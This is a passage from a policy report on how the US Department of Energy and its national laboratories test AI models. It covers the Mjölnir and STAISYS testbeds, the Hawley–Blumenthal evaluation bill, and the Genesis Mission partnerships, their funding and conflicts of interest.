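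These partnerships are meant to protect American models from theft and copying, not to test whether the models would help someone build a weapon. The laboratories could still learn a good deal about a model during a joint exercise. The deadline passed in early October, and it is unclear whether DOE has formed any partnerships under the memorandum.

The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security AI computing, including a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. DOE helps write the plan but does not lead it. Trump also did not name an energy official among the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in October to coordinate federal AI policy.

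One clause of the memorandum is relevant to the problem NNSA faced when Trump banned Anthropic's products. The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the possible reasons listed include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency head must approve each exception and report it to the White House, so safety testing has no guaranteed exemption, but an agency could use an exception to keep testing a company's models after it stops buying them.

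### Livermore's Mjölnir testbed

A laboratory can offer tests without waiting for the White House or the Commerce Department. Lawrence Livermore and DOE's energy cybersecurity office have built the Mjölnir AI Testbed. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and researchers can use it to examine AI models before relying on them.

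Users upload a model and attack it. The testbed measures how easily an attacker could manipulate the model or make it leak information. For example, an attacker might slightly alter the readings a model receives so that it misjudges electricity demand. Because the testbed runs the same attacks on different models, a utility can compare how robust they are.

One advantage of the testbed over the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic is that the customer can order the test. A utility choosing between two models wants to know their faults, whereas a developer may prefer not to publicise them. The public also benefits if utilities refuse to buy fragile models.

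But a utility can upload a model only if it has the model's files, and the leading developers usually keep those on their own servers. The testbed would not replace NNSA's red teaming, because it examines whether someone can attack a model rather than whether a model can help someone attack others.

Sandia is developing a related project with the same DOE office. STAISYS, or Scaled Testing for AI Systems, evaluates AI in simulations of critical energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. Simulations are particularly useful for testing AI agents, which carry out many steps without a human prompt. In a simulated power grid, a tester can watch each step without putting anyone's electricity at risk. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave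 in the real world. He said that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

### A mandatory programme at DOE

The most ambitious proposal would make developers submit their models to DOE. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would give the department 90 days to set up a testing programme and require every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part.

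DOE could demand the system's code, training data and weights. It would offer classified tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a report on the risks it found. It would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under the bill, a company that released a system without taking part in the programme would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that joined the programme and gave DOE what it asked for could release its model even if the tests went badly. Like the CRADA, the bill leaves open who would act on a bad result.

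The best argument for the bill is that it would give DOE's testers the access they now have to ask for. A developer could not withdraw a model because it disliked the early findings, or offer only the version with its safeguards on. Senator Hawley's office argues in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the risks are growing "unchecked and underreported" and that the programme would bring real transparency. The programme would inform DOE and Congress, but the bill does not require DOE to publish its test results.

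The main objection is that mandatory testing could slow American companies down. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted White House warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. Since the bill does not make developers wait for a good result, most of the delay would come from preparing material for DOE. A more serious concern is that if DOE collected the weights of every leading model, a single breach could expose them all.

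The bill would also have DOE assess much more than weapons. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, areas in which a physics laboratory has little expertise. Its definition of losing control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so an ordinary chatbot error might count. DOE would need a narrower list to produce useful figures.

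LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill contains no funding for the tests. An earlier proposal, the now-defunct Department of Energy AI Act, was introduced on July 10, 2024, and would have given DOE $2.4 billion a year for five years, partly to evaluate AI risks. However, AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* describes it as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies. A workable programme would need both funding and the right of access.

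### Moving CAISSI to DOE

Some members of Congress have discussed moving Commerce's testing centre to another department, and DOE is one of the candidates. The argument for moving it is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a successful industry's products. DOE has national security expertise and supercomputers. If the centre moved there, DOE's laboratories could test a model without waiting for another department to negotiate access.

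However, DOE has a similar conflict of interest, because it promotes AI for science and depends on the same companies to supply it. Moving the centre also would not oblige anyone to follow its advice. Transformer does not expect a move soon.

Congress is closer to strengthening the centre within the Commerce Department. In late June 2026, a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST but keeping it within the department. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors have not introduced the full bill.

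### Secure computing at the laboratories

In a third approach, developers and DOE laboratories would share secure computers. A developer would install its model on a protected machine at a laboratory, where scientists with clearances could ask it classified questions about weapons. The developer would not see the questions, and the laboratory would not need a copy of the weights outside that machine. This would remove the obstacle that forced NNSA to give Anthropic a list of warning signs written for people without full access.

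This kind of partnership has some support among specialists. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do the most to secure AI. Joint investment by government and AI companies ranked sixth in importance. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights even while the model is running, ranked fourth. A laboratory would probably need both before a developer trusted it with an unreleased model.

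A small group produced the ranking. Three of the people who wrote the paper have a financial interest in it because they work for Irregular, which tests AI models and advises on their security. They disclose that the recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a broader case for computing at the three weapons laboratories. It proposes an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would do research. The facility would also support tests of how adversaries might use AI to create new threats. The paper admits that the laboratories have not warned effectively that current security plans may be unsuited to powerful AI, and that they would have to overhaul their own culture and procedures.

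The main advantage of such a facility is that the tests would use the same models and computers as the laboratories' most advanced research, so the testers would understand what a skilled user can achieve. But the facility would worsen the conflict of interest described earlier and be an attractive target for spies. A separate test site, with its own staff and budget, would cost more but reduce both problems.

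The government has taken only a first step, by ordering the computing plan in its June memorandum. A laboratory and a developer could start sooner with one model on one isolated machine. They would need to agree in advance on how to protect the weights and what the laboratory may tell other agencies about the results.

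## The Genesis Mission and AI companies inside the laboratories

A private developer's AI model already runs on a classified computer at Los Alamos, but scientists use it for national security research, not to test whether it is dangerous. Since 2025, most of the laboratories' new agreements with AI companies have been about using models. The biggest effort is DOE's Genesis Mission, to which 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits in October 2026. The published figures do not show how much, if any, is for safety evaluation.

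### OpenAI's models on Venado

Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, opened in April 2024. Los Alamos first used it for unclassified science but had always planned to move it to a secure network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install a reasoning model on Venado, and that about 15,000 scientists would get access to OpenAI's models. By August 28, 2025, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

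The classified network lets scientists ask questions they could not type into an ordinary chatbot, and it also keeps the results secret. Los Alamos publicised Venado's early successes, but the public will probably hear much less about what scientists achieve with o3 or the mistakes it makes.

OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would review some uses of the models and advise on AI safety, including in work to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They know the models better than anyone at the laboratory, so their advice should be useful. But their advice cannot replace an independent test, because they work for the company that supplies the models.

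OpenAI also held an "AI Jam" with the laboratories in 2025. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields, judged the answers and gave OpenAI structured feedback for developing later systems. That many specialists can find mistakes in far more subjects than a company's own staff can. However, OpenAI's accounts of the event include no scores or list of faults, so other developers and the public learned little from it.

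### The order and the consortium

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. Under his order, published as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), DOE must build a shared platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The order also tells the energy secretary to write rules for working with outside partners:

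- standard contracts, including CRADAs and agreements for sharing data and models
- policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those from experiments that an AI system directs
- uniform cybersecurity and data-access rules that cover classified information, privacy and export controls
- procedures for vetting everyone who wants to use the platform

The order requires partnerships to protect federal research and "maximize public benefit", but it does not define that benefit or mention testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an executive order cannot provide new funding or legal authority. It also sees the mission as a chance to modernise oversight of research that people could use for good or harm.

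DOE must report to the president every year on what the partnerships have achieved. The first report was due on November 24, 2026, but the order does not require DOE to publish it.

The MOUs that DOE signed with 24 organizations in December 2025 were the first step toward these partnerships. OpenAI described its MOU as a framework for sharing information and discussing later agreements. Other companies have signed since. Hansen of MeriTalk wrote that Reflection AI signed one in May 2026 to provide an open-source AI platform for all 17 laboratories.

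In February 2026 DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to help members find partners and funding (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). RTI International runs it for the department. By July its members included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies.

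One of the consortium's four working groups covers the development and validation of AI models. FedScoop described part of the group's task as making sure that models are reliable, which does not require it to look for dangerous abilities. Scale AI, which made the chemistry benchmark for CAISSI, joined the consortium in July and offered its experience in building such tests. NIST joined the mission in August, but it announced work through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, not through CAISSI (NIST, 2026).

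### Rules for the teams that DOE funds

The consortium leaves detailed terms to later project agreements. The Department of Energy's most complete published rules are for research teams that share $293 million in Genesis funding. They appear in its model contracts, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026).

The vetting rules are strict. Foreign organizations need a waiver to take part. DOE bars any company that China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus owns or controls, and anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". DOE can keep investigating the team during the project, and members cannot appeal its decisions. Teams must do the work in the United States unless DOE agrees otherwise.

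Each partner owns the data and models it develops alone, and the partners share ownership of what they develop together. They have three options for ownership when they retrain an existing model for a new task. The partner that does the training can own the new weights, both partners can own them, or the laboratory can own the model's architecture and training code while the company owns the weights. Under the last option, the company could own what the model learned from government data, though the laboratory would have a free licence for government purposes.

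The contracts also restrict outside cloud services. The partners must approve each service in advance, and the service must have controls that stop the provider from keeping or training on their data.

These contracts have better safety terms than an ordinary CRADA. Before the partners release a model or dataset that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, they must red team it and assess its safety. They can restrict access to it or withhold it. They must also keep records detailed enough for a safety audit.

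But the partners do this testing themselves, and the rule seems to cover what the project produces, not a model the company already sells. The laboratory may use the company's existing model only for the project, so its scientists would need a separate agreement to test that model for other dangers. Both sides must also review benchmark results before either publishes them.

### Credits, discounts and cash

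On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from consortium members, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. OpenAI listed its own commitments the same day.

| OpenAI's commitment | Value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 researchers | $4 million | Access worth about $2,000 each |
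| Two large research campaigns | $3 million | Credits for using its models |
| Cheaper use of its models | Up to $7.5 million | A discount: researchers pay $2.5 million for up to $10 million of use |
| GPT-Rosalind, early access to new models, and advanced cyber capabilities | No figure | Access for selected researchers |

The listed support is worth up to $14.5 million. Slightly more than half is a discount, which researchers receive only if they spend from their own budgets.

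The October pledges were much larger. According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, the chipmaker Nvidia promised $1 billion and its rival AMD $500 million, together almost two-thirds of the total. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. AMP and Emerald AI promised $100 million each, and Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron $50 million each. It is unclear whether OpenAI's $200 million includes its July commitments.

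According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, the companies pledged credits and tools, not cash, and the White House did not explain how it valued them, how agencies would share them or how long they would last. But Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, described the companies as putting more money into the mission. Amazon's pledge is for "up to" $50 million over three years, and researchers will use the credits on existing contracts.

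The $2.4 billion may therefore overstate what the companies are giving up. NIH and GAO similarly disagreed about the value of the free Taxol. Credits can also win future customers. A partner named Sengupta told ExecutiveGov that after the investment "the revenue will flow", but also called the arrangement "less about money" than about building something together.

Neither OpenAI's list nor the published breakdown of the October pledges includes an item for safety evaluation. OpenAI's offer of early access comes closest. Setting aside 0.5% of the $2.4 billion for safety evaluation would provide $12 million, more than CAISI's regular annual budget. Credits cannot pay the biologists and weapons scientists who would design the tests, so DOE would have to pay them.

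The Genesis Mission can draw on public funds. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reported that more than 15 agencies had made commitments, which together were worth more than twice what the companies pledged in October.

### Biology models and biological data

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialised bioscience model, to selected laboratory researchers with "eligible" biology projects. Its announcement does not explain what makes a project eligible. Limiting access makes sense for a model that might give dangerous help. The laboratories also employ people who could judge how much help it gives, but OpenAI is offering the model for research, not for testing its risks.

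A separate biology agreement is mainly about data. In October 2026 DOE, NIH and Biohub, a philanthropic research organization, signed an MOU to build an open collection of biological data. They want to use it to train models that predict how a living cell will respond to a drug or another change. ExecutiveGov reported that DOE was investing more than $500 million over five years and Biohub $500 million. Biohub's money is for its own Virtual Biology Initiative and DOE's is for cell research, so these sums are not payments between the partners.

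NIH will supply health data and imaging resources, Biohub will supply AI technology, and DOE will supply supercomputers, automated laboratories and facilities such as the Joint Genome Institute. The plan resembles the Human Genome Project, in which the Joint Genome Institute helped produce data that anyone could use. Open data would let university scientists build models without buying access from a company.

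Some biological data could also be used to train a model to design something harmful. DOE's contracts for funded teams require a safety review before such data is released, and the MOU's partners could adopt the same rule. ExecutiveGov's account of their plans does not mention such a review.

### What the mission has produced

DOE had announced 278 team awards by the end of the summer, and companies took part in more of them than universities or laboratories did. In October, DOE added $159 million for 12 larger projects. Funded teams can apply to use the mission's platform and a gateway to AI models, according to a DOE help page.

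In October DOE released Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance for AI coding tools. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the package covers AI safety and the evaluation and monitoring of AI agents. For example, a researcher can ask a coding tool to check a program's safety, and the tool will draw on DOE's advice. This should help scientists use AI more carefully, but it does not show whether a developer's new model could help someone make a weapon.

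These are contracts and tools, not scientific discoveries. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and it is much too early to judge whether it will succeed. OpenAI's two campaigns are still plans. One would search for better superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. The other would map where AI can already advance science using existing knowledge and data. That map could also help with safety, because it might show which kinds of harmful research no longer require new experiments.

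### More entry points for spies

In CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that a laboratory that shares data with many companies gives spies more places to steal it. Laboratories keep nuclear weapons systems on closed networks, but much of the computing around them is less restricted. As laboratory networks become harder to penetrate, spies have more reason to attack a partner with weaker security. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

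He also worries that the United States could mistake a commercial theft for spying on its nuclear arsenal. A hacker who only wanted a company's model weights might break into a system close to nuclear research, and American officials could retaliate far more strongly than they would if they understood the motive. The risk of such retaliation might deter some attackers. Wentz also accepts that the partnerships have benefits, such as AI that helps detect intrusions.

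He proposes three safeguards. Congress should renew the 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The government should designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack. Finally, DOE should approve members and verify their identities before they can use the American Science Cloud, its shared system for scientific data. It should also keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

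Wentz wrote before DOE had designed the cloud. The Genesis order has since required strict vetting and access rules. The contracts for funded teams limit each user to the access they need, require logs and make partners report security incidents to each other promptly. A DOE fact sheet describes plans to control access to individual data and keep an audit trail. DOE has therefore accepted much of his third proposal on paper. Even with strict rules for DOE's own system, attackers could still target the companies' systems, which is why his second proposal matters.

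### Testing a supplier's model

A laboratory that reports a serious fault in a supplier's model may lose a tool its own scientists use every day. Even without a threat from the company, managers may put off a study that could delay the next version of the model, especially if their own projects need it.

The laboratories' financial dependence on the companies is probably still small. If the companies delivered all $2.4 billion in three years and gave it only to DOE's laboratories, the $800 million a year would be less than 4% of the $21.3 billion the 16 contractor-run laboratories spent in fiscal year 2024. Dependence on a particular model in daily work may be harder to end. When Trump banned Anthropic's products in February 2026, laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude.

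PYMNTS, a business news site, raised a related concern that the mission could entrench today's largest cloud companies and chipmakers. DOE has promised that products for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", which should make it easier for laboratories to change suppliers quickly and leave them less vulnerable in a dispute with one. Reflection's open-source platform and Argonne's service that runs AI models on the laboratory's own computers could also help.

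But being able to switch does not make a test independent, and neither DOE nor the companies seem to have publicly addressed that concern. OpenAI says researchers should challenge its models' outputs and validate the results. That is good advice for checking scientific answers, but it does not settle who should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The contracts for funded teams require a recipient to disclose any relationship that makes it unable, or makes it seem unable, to be impartial, and to agree with DOE on how to deal with it. But this clause applies to the organizations receiving the money, not to a laboratory testing its supplier's model. DOE could require the same disclosure from its testers, including how much free or discounted computing their laboratory gets from the developer.

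DOE would do better to give testing to a small group with its own budget, whose managers do not run Genesis projects and whose members would keep their jobs if the supplier left, than to have each model tested at a laboratory that does not use it. The second approach would be difficult with OpenAI, because all three weapons laboratories share Venado and the company is offering Codex to researchers across the system.
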